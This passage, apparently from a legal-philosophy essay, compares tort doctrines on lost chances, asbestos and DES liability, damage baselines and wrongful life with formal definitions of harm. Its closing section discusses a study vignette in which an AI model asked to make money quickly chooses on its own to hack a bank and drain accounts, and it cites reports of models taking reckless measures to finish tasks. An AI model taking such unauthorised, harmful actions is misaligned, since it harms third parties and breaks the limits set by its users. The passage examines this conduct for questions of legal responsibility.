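Pressman calls the two methods "subtraction" and "ratio" and prefers the ratio, following the legal scholars Robert Rhee and Kenneth Simons. In *Herskovits*, subtraction gives 14% of full damages and the ratio gives 14/75, or 19%. Nearly all courts use subtraction, and recent drafts of the Restatement adopt the same method.

The choice between these methods depends on what the damages are for. If the injury is the lost chance, subtraction measures its size. If the injury is the death and the only doubt is whether negligence caused it, the ratio gives the probability that it did, assuming proper care never hurts anyone. Pressman takes the second view and says these claims concern a "chance of caused loss" rather than a "caused loss of chance."

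This view partly answers Baroness Hale's objection. A Massachusetts model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, quotes a ruling that jurors may hold a doctor liable for causing a death or a lost chance, but not both. That prevents double payment but leaves the imbalance she disliked, because a claimant with strong evidence still recovers in full. Pressman would remove that imbalance by awarding partial damages in every tort case. In *Manko v. United States*, a vaccine multiplied the risk of a nerve disorder by 3.396, and a man who developed the disorder recovered full damages. Under the ratio method he would have received about 71% of them. In *Marder v. G.D. Searle*, an intrauterine device raised the risk of a pelvic disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. The claimant received nothing, but the ratio method would have given her between 23% and 47% of her damages.

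Baroness Hale and Pressman therefore agree on what the doctrine logically implies, but disagree about whether to accept it. Her concern about cost has some force, since parties now argue only about whether the probability is above or below 50%, and would instead have to argue about every percentage point. Other scholars want to confine the doctrine to medicine. Mark Geistfeld, for instance, would not let a careless doctor escape liability because the patient was already ill, but would let the court reduce the damages for that reason. That fits the doctor's duty to treat the illness, but it does not explain why someone with a 49% chance of having been poisoned by a factory should get nothing.

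### Three numbers for the same treatment

Much of the confusion about lost chances comes from mixing up three quantities. Each compares what was done with a default, such as proper care.

- The **drop in survival probability** is the chance of survival under the default minus the chance after what was done. Both chances date from before anyone knows the outcome.
- The **probability that the default would have saved this patient** applies only to a patient who has died. It is the probability of necessity from the section on the but-for test.
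- The **expected counterfactual harm** is the probability, before the outcome, that the patient will die and would have lived under the default. (This assumes that survival is worth 1 and death 0.)

Let k be the share of all patients who die because of what was done, s the share who live because of it, and d the share who die for any reason. The drop in the chance of survival is k − s and the expected harm is k, so the two are equal when s is zero. The probability that the default would have saved a patient who died is k/d.

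The table applies these formulas to Mr Gregg's figures and to the two treatments from the first section. The row for Mr Gregg assumes that earlier treatment never hurts anyone.

| What was done, and the default | Survival under the default | Actual survival | Drop | Would have saved a patient who died | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late treatment instead of prompt (*Gregg*) | 42% | 25% | 17 points | 17/75 = 23% | 0.17 |
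| Nothing instead of treatment 1 | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 30/50 = 60% | 0.30 |
| Nothing instead of treatment 2 | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 40/50 = 80% | 0.40 |
| Treatment 2 instead of nothing | 50% | 80% | −30 points | 10/20 = 50% | 0.10 |

The 23% applies to a hypothetical patient who was not cured, whereas Mr Gregg was still alive when the House of Lords ruled. Lord Phillips also thought the 17-point drop rested on a mistake. The 42% came from a model of a hundred patients with Mr Gregg's type of cancer, while the 25% was an estimate of his own prospects at the trial, which took account of his relapses and the years he had survived since. The difference between them therefore did not measure the effect of the delay. When lawyers asked about the delay, the medical expert estimated that it had reduced the chance from about 30% to about 10%. Those figures give a drop of 20 points and, for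 a patient who died, a 20/90 (22%) probability that the delay caused the death.

Lord Nicholls made a different mistake in trying to show that the law is arbitrary. He contrasted a patient whose chance falls from 60% to 40%, who can recover full damages, with one whose chance falls from 40% to zero, who gets no damages. But if the first patient dies, the probability that proper care would have saved him is only 20/60, or 33%, again assuming that care never does harm. For the second patient it is 40%. A court that looked only at whether the original chance was above one-half would therefore compensate only the first patient, even though the second has the stronger claim. Pressman finds the same confusion in American courts.

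The rows for withheld treatment show why survival figures are not enough to set damages. Withholding either treatment lowers survival from 80% to 50%, so the subtraction method gives each bereaved family 30% of full damages and the ratio method gives 60%. The ratio method is correct for treatment 1. But treatment 2 cures more people and also kills some, so withholding it causes 40 deaths per hundred patients and prevents ten. Of the 50 patients who die without treatment 2, 40 would have lived with it, so the correct figure for each is 80%. The ten people saved by the omission are no reason to reduce the other families' damages. Someone who cared only about giving doctors the right incentives might still defend the net figure, since withholding treatment 2 causes 30 more deaths than it prevents.

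A net measure fails more seriously when a doctor gives treatment 2 to people who would otherwise go untreated. The treatment raises their chance of survival on average, so there is no average loss of chance, and the Massachusetts formula gives a negative award. But ten in every hundred patients die who would have lived untreated, and only the expected harm includes these deaths before the outcome is known.

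The quantities also apply at different times. An agent deciding what to do needs the expected harm, or the drop in the chance of survival if only average survival matters. Once a patient has died, what matters is the probability that the default would have saved that patient. For a death, Richens and colleagues' formula multiplies this probability by the value of a life when utility is measured in money. The ratio method gives the same amount only if nobody lived because of what was done, so its amount is too low when a doctor withholds treatment 2. The subtraction method values a claim that arises only after the outcome with a number calculated before it.

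### Injuries from an unknown source

In Mr Gregg's case, the doubt was whether treatment would have worked. In other cases, an injury has several possible causes and the claimant cannot prove which one was responsible. *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988) concerned a premature baby who went blind. A junior doctor had misplaced a catheter, so a monitor failed to show that the baby was receiving too much oxygen. Excess oxygen can damage the eyes, but so can several conditions that the baby had. The Court of Appeal thought it was enough that the mistake had added to the risk. The House of Lords disagreed and required proof that the oxygen had probably caused or contributed to the blindness.

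Fourteen years later, in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the same court made an exception. More than one employer had carelessly exposed the workers to asbestos, and they had developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. The medical evidence was that a single fibre had probably started the disease, and nobody could tell where it came from. Each employer could say that the fibre had probably come from somewhere else, so under the usual rule the workers could not have recovered damages from any of them. The House of Lords held that an employer who had materially increased the risk was liable.

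Courts also had to decide how much each employer should pay. Suppose a claim is worth £200,000 and three employers were responsible for 40%, 40% and 20% of the exposure. Under *Fairchild*, the third employer could have to pay the whole sum if the others had gone out of business, despite an 80% chance that its asbestos did not cause the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, so the third would pay £40,000. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, in the Compensation Act 2006. A victim can again recover the full amount from one employer, which can then seek contributions from the others.

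*Barker* is the closest of these decisions to the harm formula. If one fibre caused the disease and no other would have done so later, the probability that the worker would have stayed well without the third employer's asbestos is 20%. The employers' shares add up to one, unlike the degrees of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern assign. But even a correct division of harm doesn't settle who should bear the loss when an employer cannot pay. Parliament placed that loss on the remaining employers rather than the dying workers, which seems fair when all the employers were careless.

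The California Supreme Court had already faced the problem on a larger scale in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made those pills.

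The rule, known as market-share liability, works best over many claims. Suppose 1,000 daughters each suffer an injury worth $100,000, and a company sold 10% of the pills. If all the pills were equally dangerous, the company caused about 100 of the injuries, a loss of $10 million. Paying each daughter $10,000 costs it the same amount. The company therefore pays for roughly the harm it did, even though no daughter can show that its pills injured her. The calculation is less reliable if the brands differed in strength or were sold in different places. Pressman notes that only a minority of American courts have accepted the rule.

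In *Fairchild* and *Sindell*, the workers and daughters could identify the kind of product that had injured them, and most of the possible sources were other defendants. In *Wilsher*, the baby's blindness might have had a natural cause. This is a good reason to treat the cases differently if the aim is to stop wrongdoers from escaping liability by blaming each other. It is a weaker reason to give the baby nothing, because the doctor's mistake may have caused the blindness, and proportional damages would reflect that possibility.

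### Whether risk is itself a harm

In all these cases except Mr Gregg's, the claimant had already suffered the injury. If a lost chance is damage in its own right, it is hard to see why anyone should have to wait for the injury before claiming. Pressman reports Simons's objection that everyone endangered by a speeding driver could then claim partial damages, even if the car hit nobody.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that risk alone is not harm. Saying that someone faces a 1% risk usually means that about one in a hundred people in that position will suffer the injury. If the world is deterministic, it is already settled which of them will be injured. Someone who stays well has lost nothing, and the 1% reflects only what other people did not know. Lord Hoffmann reasoned similarly about Mr Gregg's cancer.

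Perry's critics reply that people have an interest in safety as well as in avoiding injury. Claire Finkelstein, another legal philosopher, argues that exposure to risk makes a person worse off even if no injury follows. People pay for safer cars, and a patient would pay for even a small chance of a cure, which gives this view some support. But these payments also make sense on Perry's view, because buyers do not know whether they will crash and pay to avoid it. It is difficult to say how a passenger is worse off after a safe journey in a dangerous car.

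John Oberdiek replies that imposing a risk on people can reduce their freedom by taking safe options away from them, an argument that does not depend on the value of a probability. Someone who secretly buries mines in a field removes the option of a safe walk across it, even if every walker happens to avoid the mines. This plausibly explains why it is wrong to endanger people, but it is less useful for measuring damage, because the value of a safe walk is not the probability of an explosion multiplied by the cost of an injury.

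Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 people to a 1% risk of an illness that causes $1 million in losses. If the factory had to pay for the risk, it would owe each person $10,000, or $10 million in total. That equals the expected cost of the illnesses, so the factory would have the same incentive to be careful as if it paid only those who fell ill. But about 990 healthy people would receive $10,000 each, and the ten or so who fell ill would receive 1% of what they had lost. Pressman adds that most people exposed to a risk would never find out about it. Those who did might suffer anxiety or pay for medical tests, but a court can assess those ordinary losses without treating risk as harm.

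Courts that treat the lost chance as an injury have not settled when a patient may claim for it. The Restatement draft on medical malpractice leaves open whether a patient can sue before the outcome is known. Mr Gregg's case is a reason not to allow this. By the time of the appeal he had gone several more years without a relapse, and Lord Phillips suspected that the delay had made his cure more painful but had not prevented it. An award for the 17-point drop in his chance of survival would have paid him for part of a death that had not happened, and nothing for the extra treatment he had endured.

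The two formal definitions agree with Perry that a person who is put at risk but escapes injury has not been harmed by the risk itself. In the formula of Richens and colleagues, a person who ends up as well off as under the default has suffered no harm, however large the risk was. Beckers and colleagues find harm only if the outcome is worse than the default utility, and the outcome for a healthy person with no other loss is not. An analyst could change either result by including safety in the utility function, but would then have to avoid counting the same danger twice, once as a loss of safety and again as the injury it leads to. An agent choosing an action should still give the risk full weight, because expected harm is calculated before anyone knows who will be injured and so counts everyone who might be.

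## The baseline for measuring damage

A court that has found a breach and a factual cause must still put a figure on the loss. It does this by comparing the victim's actual position with a baseline. There are three main candidates:

- **The earlier position** is the victim's situation just before the wrong.
- **The no-wrong position** is the situation the victim would be in now if the wrong had not happened.
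- **The entitled position** is the situation the victim would be in if the defendant had delivered everything the victim had a right to, such as a promised result.

All three baselines give the same answer for a simple theft of £100. Their answers differ when the victim's situation was already changing, or when the defendant had promised to improve it.

### The surgeon who promised a perfect hand

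Tort courts measure damage against the no-wrong position, which is where the claimant would have been without the wrong. Lord Blackburn gave the standard statement of this rule in *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal* (1880), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords. A company had mined the coal under a man's small plot, wrongly believing that it owned the coal. The man was entitled to the sum that would put him in the no-wrong position. He could not have mined so small a plot himself, so he had lost only the royalty that a neighbouring mine would have paid him.

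In contract cases, courts normally measure damage against the position the claimant was entitled to. In the English case *Robinson v Harman* (1848), a man agreed to grant a lease of a house although he had no power to do so. Baron Parke held that damages should put the would-be tenant, as far as money could, where he would have been if the landlord had kept the agreement.

*Hawkins v McGee* (1929), a New Hampshire case, shows how much the baselines can differ. George Hawkins had a scarred palm from an electrical burn. Dr McGee promised him a perfect hand and grafted skin from Hawkins's chest onto the palm, which left the hand worse than before and covered in hair. The trial judge let the jury compensate Hawkins for his pain and for the deterioration of the hand. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the correct measure was the difference in value between the promised hand and the one he got.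 It excluded the pain of the operation because Hawkins would have endured that even if the operation had succeeded.

Suppose a perfect hand is worth $10,000 and the scarred hand was worth $6,000. Without surgery, the scar would have tightened, reducing the hand's value to $5,000 by the trial. A competent graft would have produced a hand worth $7,500.

| Baseline | Value of the hand on that baseline | Damages if the actual hand is worth $3,000 | Damages if it is worth $8,000 |
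|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier position | $6,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| No wrong, where the wrong was operating at all | $5,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| No wrong, where the wrong was clumsy surgery | $7,500 | $4,500 | $0 |
| Entitled position | $10,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 |

The no-wrong position has two rows because it depends on what the surgeon did wrong. If he hid the risks from a patient who would otherwise have refused, the alternative is no operation. If he operated carelessly, the alternative is a competent operation. In the last column, the surgery has improved the hand, but the surgeon still owes $2,000 because he promised a better result.

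Neither definition of harm easily reproduces the last row. Suppose no surgeon could have made the hand perfect. The formula of Richens and colleagues compares what happened with the result of a default action, and none of the possible actions leads to a hand worth $10,000. Beckers and colleagues can set the default utility at the value of a perfect hand. But in their companion paper's measure, which Richens and colleagues reproduce, the default only caps the loss. The measure still compares what happened with an outcome that some alternative action would cause, so the harm is $7,500 − $3,000 = $4,500.

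Beckers and colleagues have a good reason for this limit. Some operations can relieve a disease only temporarily. Even if the patient's default utility is full health, it would be strange to conclude that a successful operation harmed the patient by not restoring full health, which was impossible. A promise changes this because the person who makes it accepts the risk that the result is unattainable. To get $7,000, an analyst must set the outcome directly by supposing that the hand turned out as promised. Richens and colleagues allow this because they let the default be an event instead of an action.

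### When doing nothing is the baseline

The choice of baseline can decide a claim that a defendant failed to help or helped badly. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a high tide broke a sea wall and flooded the claimants' land. A public authority had the power to repair the wall but did the work so badly that the flood lasted 178 days, when competent workers would have finished in 14. The land was flooded for 164 days longer than it would have been with a competent repair, but no longer than if the authority had done nothing. The House of Lords held that the authority was not liable.

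Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows (2024), in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, drew a general rule for England from this and later cases. The baseline for deciding whether a defendant made matters worse is what would have happened if the defendant had done nothing at all and had never begun the activity. A fire brigade was therefore liable when it turned off a building's sprinklers and the fire spread, because the building would have survived if the brigade had stayed away. A driver who parks on a hill without applying the handbrake is also liable, even though forgetting the brake looks like an omission, because the car would not have rolled into anything if the driver had never taken it out.

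Defendants are not always liable when they leave people worse off than if they had done nothing, as *Tindall* shows. Early one winter morning, a man named Kendall skidded on black ice, got out of his car and began waving at other drivers to slow down. The police arrived, and he left in an ambulance. The officers swept up the debris and put out a warning sign, then took the sign away and drove off. About twenty minutes later, another car skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing both drivers. Mr Tindall's widow argued that the road had become more dangerous than if the police had never come, because Mr Kendall would have carried on warning people. For the purposes of the appeal, the police accepted that he would have. She still lost, because the court required that the officers knew, or should have known, that their arrival was displacing someone else's efforts to help,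 and nothing alleged against them showed that.

In exceptional cases, the law requires people to protect others. According to a list by Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel that the judges quote, a person may have such a duty because they took responsibility for the victim, prevented someone else from helping, have special control over the danger, or have a status such as being a parent. The baseline for the loss is then what would have happened if the defendant had performed the duty. The judge in *Barnett* therefore imagined that a doctor had come to see the watchman, not that the casualty department had been empty.

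English courts therefore use two baselines in the same claim. For the speeding driver in the section on the but-for test, they would compare the journey with staying at home to decide whether he owed the child a duty. They would compare driving at 45 mph with driving at 30 mph to decide whether his speed caused the injury. Wright's objection to removing the whole journey applies only to the second comparison.

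Duty also helps with a dispute that Beckers and colleagues describe but do not try to settle. A hospital uses an automated system to look for brain tumours in scans. The system is more accurate overall than human experts, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human expert would probably have found. The hospital says the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under the policy of using the system. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default utility. A court would ask what reasonable care required. If the hospital should have had a doctor check the scan, the baseline includes that check. If relying on the system was reasonable, the family has no negligence claim, even though a human would have saved the patient. (A later section considers the objection that a definition of harm based on duty is circular.)

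### Golf clubs, tips and bystanders

Both groups of researchers use everyday examples, such as the golf clubs in the first section, to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. The table lists their defaults alongside the baseline an English or American court would probably use.

| Case | Default in the papers | Probable legal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A friend decides not to give someone golf clubs | No clubs | No clubs |
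| A shop clerk withholds clubs the customer has paid for | Clubs | Clubs |
| A professional golfer stops buying his caddy a new set each season | Clubs | No clubs, unless the caddy's contract included them |
| A diner in the United States leaves no tip | A tip | No tip |
| A diner in a country without tipping leaves no tip | No tip | No tip |
| A bystander does not treat a dying patient | No treatment | No treatment |
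| A doctor with a duty to treat the patient does nothing | The treatment in the guidelines | Proper treatment |

The disagreements are over the caddy and the American waiter, who both reasonably expect a payment because they have nearly always received it. For Beckers and colleagues, that expectation can be enough to set the baseline, since the waiter's income depends on tips. A court normally requires an enforceable promise or some other legal duty, and an ordinary tip is voluntary.

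The broader default seems better for an AI agent that pays restaurant bills. If the agent saves its users money by never tipping, it breaks no law, but waiters lose income they rely on, and a measure of harm should probably count that loss. However, the legal baseline is easier to establish, because people can look it up. Expectations also change as behaviour changes. If enough agents stopped tipping, waiters would stop expecting tips, and the measure would no longer count the harm, even though their incomes stayed low.

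Another version of the golf example, from Richens and colleagues, shows a difference between default actions and default utilities. Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Bob's utility is 0 if he is robbed, 1 if he is safe without the clubs and 2 if he is safe with them. Eve's robbery counts as harm only if the default utility is above 0. But then Alice's decision also led to an outcome below the default, and giving Bob the clubs would have led to a better one, so Alice harmed him too under the definition of Beckers and colleagues.

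With default actions, each person has a separate baseline. Eve's is not robbing Bob and Alice's is not giving him clubs, so only Eve harms him. Tort law also sets a separate baseline for each person, because a duty belongs to a particular person. Beckers and colleagues already allow the default utility to vary with context, so they could respond by also letting it vary with the person whose conduct is being judged.

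Gifts from other people raise a similar problem. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals it, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $1. If the default utility is $1, Bob does not end up below it, so Alice did not harm him under the definition. The full theft counts as harm only if the default is at least $2, which is more than Bob ever had. The path-specific formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of $1 if the analyst leaves out the path through Eve's generosity. Courts reach the same answer by ignoring some benefits, so that a gift like Eve's does not reduce the damages Alice owes. English judges do not deduct charitable gifts or the proceeds of a victim's own insurance from damages, and the American collateral source rule is similar.

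### The guideline and the rare allergy

The choice of baseline also underlies the dispute in the first section over a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and triggers a rare allergy. Beckers and colleagues object that the measured harm is zero if the baseline comes from the guidelines, and Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline should fit the question.

Treatment 2 shows how much the answer can vary. For a patient who has died after receiving it, the figures from the section on the but-for test give a harm of:

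- 0 if the default is treatment 2, because an action cannot do worse than itself;
- 0.5 if the default is no treatment;
- 0.8 if the default is treatment 1.

None of these figures is wrong, but they correspond to different questions: whether the doctor departed from the guidelines, whether the drug killed the patient, and whether the patient should have had the other drug.

Richens and colleagues add that the definition from Beckers and colleagues has a similar problem, because under it no action is harmful if the person still reaches the default utility.

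The reply answers the objection to the formula, but the objection is still a useful warning about how people might use the formula. Richens and colleagues suggest a standard clinical policy as the natural default for judging negligence. If a designer built that default into a medical system and used it for every purpose, the system would record no harm whenever it followed the guidelines, however many patients had allergic reactions. Comparing each treatment with both the treatment in the guidelines and no treatment would be safer.

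Legal systems also use both comparisons, for different purposes. In a negligence claim, the court compares the doctor's conduct with proper care. Britain's vaccine damage scheme pays people whom a vaccine has severely disabled, without requiring proof that a doctor was careless. Its officials need to compare the person's condition with what it would have been without the vaccine.

### Losses that were coming anyway

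The baseline is the position the victim would have been in without the wrong, including any other bad luck. Under the thin-skull rule, a defendant must pay for the full injury to a frail victim. But if the victim's condition would have caused the same loss later, the defendant pays only for bringing it forward. Suppose a worker with a weak spine earns £30,000 a year and expects to work for 20 more years. A careless driver ends his career today. If his spine would certainly have forced him to retire in five years, the driver owes him £150,000 in lost earnings rather than £600,000.

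If early retirement was only a possibility, English courts reduce the award in proportion to how likely it was. Lord Diplock explained in *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970), an appeal from Northern Ireland, that judges decide past facts on the balance of probabilities but must estimate the chances of future events and reflect them in the damages. With a 40% chance of retirement after five years, the worker's expected loss is 0.6 × £600,000 + 0.4 × £150,000 = £420,000. The courts did not use this proportional approach to decide whether the defendant caused Mr Gregg's loss, so he received nothing for his lost chance of recovery.

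An extreme American example is *Dillon v Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), from New Hampshire. A boy playing on a bridge lost his balance and grabbed an electric wire, which killed him. Without the current, he would have fallen. The court held that if the fall would probably have killed him, his life had no remaining value for the purpose of damages, and the company would owe at most compensation for any suffering the shock caused. If the fall would only have disabled him, the company would owe the value of his life with that disability.

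Other cases concern an event that happens after the injury but before the trial. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a careless driver injured a man's leg. A robber later shot him in the same leg, and surgeons amputated it. Suppose the man had 20 working years left when the driver injured him, and the shooting happened three years later. The first injury cost him £4,000 a year, and the amputation cost him a further £6,000 a year. The driver argued that his liability ended with the amputation, which in this example would limit it to £12,000. The House of Lords required him to pay for the original injury as if the shooting had not happened, which comes to £80,000. The robber would have owed only the additional £6,000 a year because he shot a man whose leg was already damaged, so under the driver's argument nobody would have owed the other £68,000.

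In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981), a butcher hurt his back at work through his employer's fault, and the injury halved his earning capacity. Three years later, an unrelated spinal disease left him unable to work at all. This time the House of Lords limited the damages to the period before the disease disabled him. The judges criticised the reasoning in *Baker* but did not overrule it, so in England the result can depend on whether the later event was a wrong or an illness.

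### Four rules in the Restatement draft

The American Law Institute has proposed a similar distinction in a draft of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Remedies. *Damages*, Sebok's symposium talk on the draft, sets out four rules for cases in which a wrong causes a loss and another event would have caused the same loss. The amounts in the table come from Sebok's example of a basketball player with five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year. A wrongdoer ends the player's career, and one year later, just before the trial, something else happens that would also have ended it.

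| | The other event is also a wrong | The other event is natural |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen at the same time | Both wrongdoers are liable, for all or part of the loss | The draft takes no position |
| The other event happens later | The first wrongdoer pays $5 million and the second pays nothing | The wrongdoer pays $1 million |

The wrongdoer is a full cause of the player's injury in all four cases but, depending on the case, may owe all of the loss, a fifth of it, or an amount that the draft does not settle. The rules also cover a case that the NESS test left open, in which a defendant burns down a house an hour before another fire would have reached it. The defendant owes the value of the house if another wrongdoer lit the later fire, but only for the loss of an hour if that fire was natural.

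Sebok does not understand why the first wrongdoer should pay $5 million when the second event is also a wrong. It seems odd that an illness would have reduced the damages to $1 million but someone else's carelessness does not.

A baseline that removes every wrong and leaves natural events in place gives a reasonable answer. If neither wrongdoer had been careless, the player would have earned $5 million, so the player should receive that amount in total. If the later event was an illness, the player would have had only one year of earnings even without the one wrong, and should receive $1 million. The same baseline explains *Baker* and *Jobling*, and it is the test proposed in the section on NESS for two people who both fail to act.

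The baseline does not fit everything courts do. When a wrong and a natural event happen at the same moment and each is enough to cause the harm, the harm would have happened without the wrong, so the baseline gives no damages. Yet Moore reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that courts almost always impose liability in such cases. This mismatch may be why the Institute declined to choose.

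Sebok has a larger objection to the rule about later natural events. He imagines a defendant who blinds an airline pilot a year before a disease would have blinded her. Under the draft, she recovers one year's pay. Sebok notes that, according to a comment in the same draft, courts should not use hypothetical events to cut off damages that actually occurred. The pilot's dismissal because of the disease is hypothetical, since she had already lost her job. He also imagines a defendant who makes a woman infertile a year before an illness would have done so. Under the draft, she can recover for one year of being unable to have children. Sebok thinks she should recover for a lifetime of disappointment, though he admits he may have no airtight argument for this.

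Sebok's examples are troubling, but the comparison in the draft correctly measures how much worse off the defendant made each woman. The pilot would have been blind from the second year whatever the defendant did. His intuition about the infertile woman makes more sense if part of what she deserves is recognition that someone wronged her. A court could award a separate sum for that without pretending that she could otherwise have had children.

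### Keeping cause separate from amount

*Dillon* shows why it matters that courts ask about cause and amount separately. Suppose the boy's life would have been worth $500,000 if he were healthy and $200,000 if he were crippled, and the fall would have had a 70% chance of killing him and a 30% chance of crippling him.

| Method | Did the current harm the boy? | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The court | Yes, it killed him | About $0, because the fall would probably have killed him |
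| Basic formula of Richens and colleagues | Yes, on average | 30% of $200,000, or $60,000 |
| Definition of Beckers and colleagues | Yes | $500,000 |

The first and last rows both show the current as the cause of the boy's death, but they give completely different amounts of damage. Beckers and colleagues treat the case like Batman's heart attack. Because the fall did not kill the boy, the analyst may hold that fact fixed and conclude that without the current he would have lived in good health. This works well for identifying the cause of his death but poorly for valuing what he lost, because nothing was going to stop his fall.

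The basic formula of Richens and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It measures the loss well, but whether an event counts as harm depends entirely on the size of that loss. If the fall would certainly have killed the boy, the formula gives zero, as it does for Mr Barnett, even though the company's electricity killed the boy and the hospital did not give Mr Barnett the arsenic that killed him. A company that kept only the harm scores from its incidents would have no record that its wire had killed someone, and the wire could still kill a person who was not already falling.

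Beckers and colleagues separate the two questions in principle, writing that it makes sense to ask how much harm occurred only after establishing that there was some. But their test for whether harm occurred already compares utilities, and their measure of the amount relies on the same imagined outcome as their test for causation. A court can use one comparison to decide who killed the boy and another to decide how much he lost by dying. A formal definition could likewise report both whether the action was an actual cause of the injury and how much worse off the person was than under the chosen baseline.

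### When the alternative is never having existed

All these comparisons assume that the victim would have existed if nobody had done wrong. In claims for "wrongful life," a disabled child sues a doctor whose carelessness led to the child's birth. In the English case *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), a woman caught rubella while pregnant, and her daughter was born with serious disabilities. The daughter argued that proper care would have revealed the infection and that her mother would then have had an abortion. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim.

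The three judges gave different reasons, which Justice Crennan quotes in a later Australian case. Lord Justice Stephenson thought that accepting the claim would mean regarding a disabled child's life as not worth preserving, and might oblige doctors to compensate children with trivial abnormalities. Lord Justice Ackner concluded that "no comparison is possible" with non-existence, so the child could not show any damage. Lord Justice Griffiths thought the best reason to reject the claim was that damages were impossible to assess.

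The Australian case was *Harriton v Stephens* (2006). Alexia Harriton's mother also had rubella, and her doctor failed to diagnose it. The High Court of Australia (2006) reported that it dismissed her appeal by six votes to one. Justice Crennan, one of the majority, considered each of the possible baselines:

- Before the doctor's mistake, Alexia was a foetus already affected by rubella, so the earlier position did not include good health.
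- Without the mistake, she would not have existed. Crennan regarded a comparison with this state as impossible rather than merely difficult, because nobody has any experience of non-existence that could serve as evidence.
- A healthy life was never available to her. Crennan called that comparison a legal fiction, which would make the doctor pay for disabilities he had not caused.

Alexia's lawyers pointed out that judges already weigh life against death when they decide whether to continue treating a very sick child. Crennan answered that those judges choose between two courses of action in the child's interests, and nobody has to prove damage. The purposes do differ, but a judge who allows treatment to stop must still have some view on whether a life of great suffering is better than no further life. Stretton (2006), in *Harriton v Stephens; Waller v James*, argues that the court's conclusions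 were unjustified, including its claim that the comparison is impossible.

A few courts have avoided the comparison. California, New Jersey and Washington allow such children to recover the extra costs of their disabilities. The New Jersey court said it based its decision on the needs of living people, not on a belief that the child would have been better off unborn. Israel's Supreme Court also allowed a claim, and according to a report that Crennan cites, two of the judges used life as a healthy child as the baseline.

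The formal definitions have the same problem. To calculate harm to Alexia, Richens and colleagues would need a utility for non-existence, and so would Beckers and colleagues if the only alternative were that she was never born. Whatever number an analyst chose would decide the case. Beckers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst outcome. If the analyst sets non-existence at 0, no life can be worse than it, so every wrongful life claim fails regardless of what the person's life is like.

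English law allows some claims by people who would never have existed without the wrong they are suing over. In *Toombes v Mitchell* (Lambert 2020), the agreed facts were that a doctor had failed to advise a woman properly about taking folic acid before pregnancy, and that with proper advice she would have waited several weeks and conceived a different child. Her daughter, Evie Toombes, was born with a spinal defect. Mrs Justice Lambert ruled that Evie had a lawful claim under the Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976, which covers some wrongs that affect a parent's ability to have a healthy child. Under the Act, a court treats the child's disabilities as the damage.

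The Act followed a report by the Law Commission, which had opposed claims for wrongful life. But where a wrong causes the conception of a disabled child, as when a man with syphilis infects a woman and their child, the Commission recommended comparing the child with the same child in good health. That healthy child could never have existed, just as Alexia Harriton could never have been born healthy. The court in *Hawkins* made the same kind of comparison when it valued a perfect hand without asking whether any surgeon could have produced it. Dr McGee's promise entitled his patient to that baseline, and Parliament can create a similar entitlement by statute, but Alexia Harriton had neither a promise nor a statute to rely on.

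## AI decisions between a person's act and the injury

The rules on intervening acts assume that the actor who comes between a defendant and an injury is human. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about a fictional case in which that actor is an AI system. A man named Henry Brown tells a widely used AI assistant to "generate money quickly," without suggesting anything illegal. The assistant considers several options, decides on its own to hack a bank, and breaks into hundreds of accounts, causing millions of dollars in losses. In one version, the developer had released the system without proper security tests.

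The but-for test rules out few possible causes. The money would still be in the bank if Brown had asked for nothing, if the assistant had chosen a lawful method, or if the developer had never released the system. A court must therefore decide whether a person is still responsible when an AI system's decision came between that person's act and the injury. Whether proper tests would have prevented the hack is a question of proof, which the next section covers.

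### Whether an AI system can break the chain

The table applies Moore's conditions for an intervening act to the assistant's decision.

| Condition | The decision to hack the bank |
|---|---|
| Comes after the defendant's act | Met |
| Contributes significantly to the harm | Met |
| Has a motive the defendant did not supply | Partly met: Brown supplied the aim of making money, but not the plan to steal it |
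| Is highly culpable | Unclear: the assistant chose theft as a means, but courts do not blame software |
| Is voluntary | Unclear: the condition concerns a person's control over their own body |
| Is free of coercion | Met here, but doubtful if Brown had ordered the hack and the developer had trained the assistant to obey |
| Comes from a responsible agent | Not met: the law does not hold an AI system answerable for what it does |

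On culpability, Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that an AI agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. But intention isn't enough to meet the last condition, which excludes small children even though they can intend things.

If every condition on Moore's list is necessary, the assistant's failure to meet the last one means that its decision does not protect anyone who acted carelessly earlier from liability. That conclusion is open to doubt because the list excludes people who cannot plan or control what they do as a normal adult can. It has no category for the assistant, which planned the theft at least as well as an adult criminal but has no more legal responsibility than a toddler.

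A court could also treat the AI system's decision as an event instead of an act. Events break the chain of causation when they are coincidences, so the court would ask how unusual it is for an AI system to choose a harmful means to a harmless end. Such choices are not very unusual. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2026 report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which AI companies described models taking reckless measures to complete difficult tasks.

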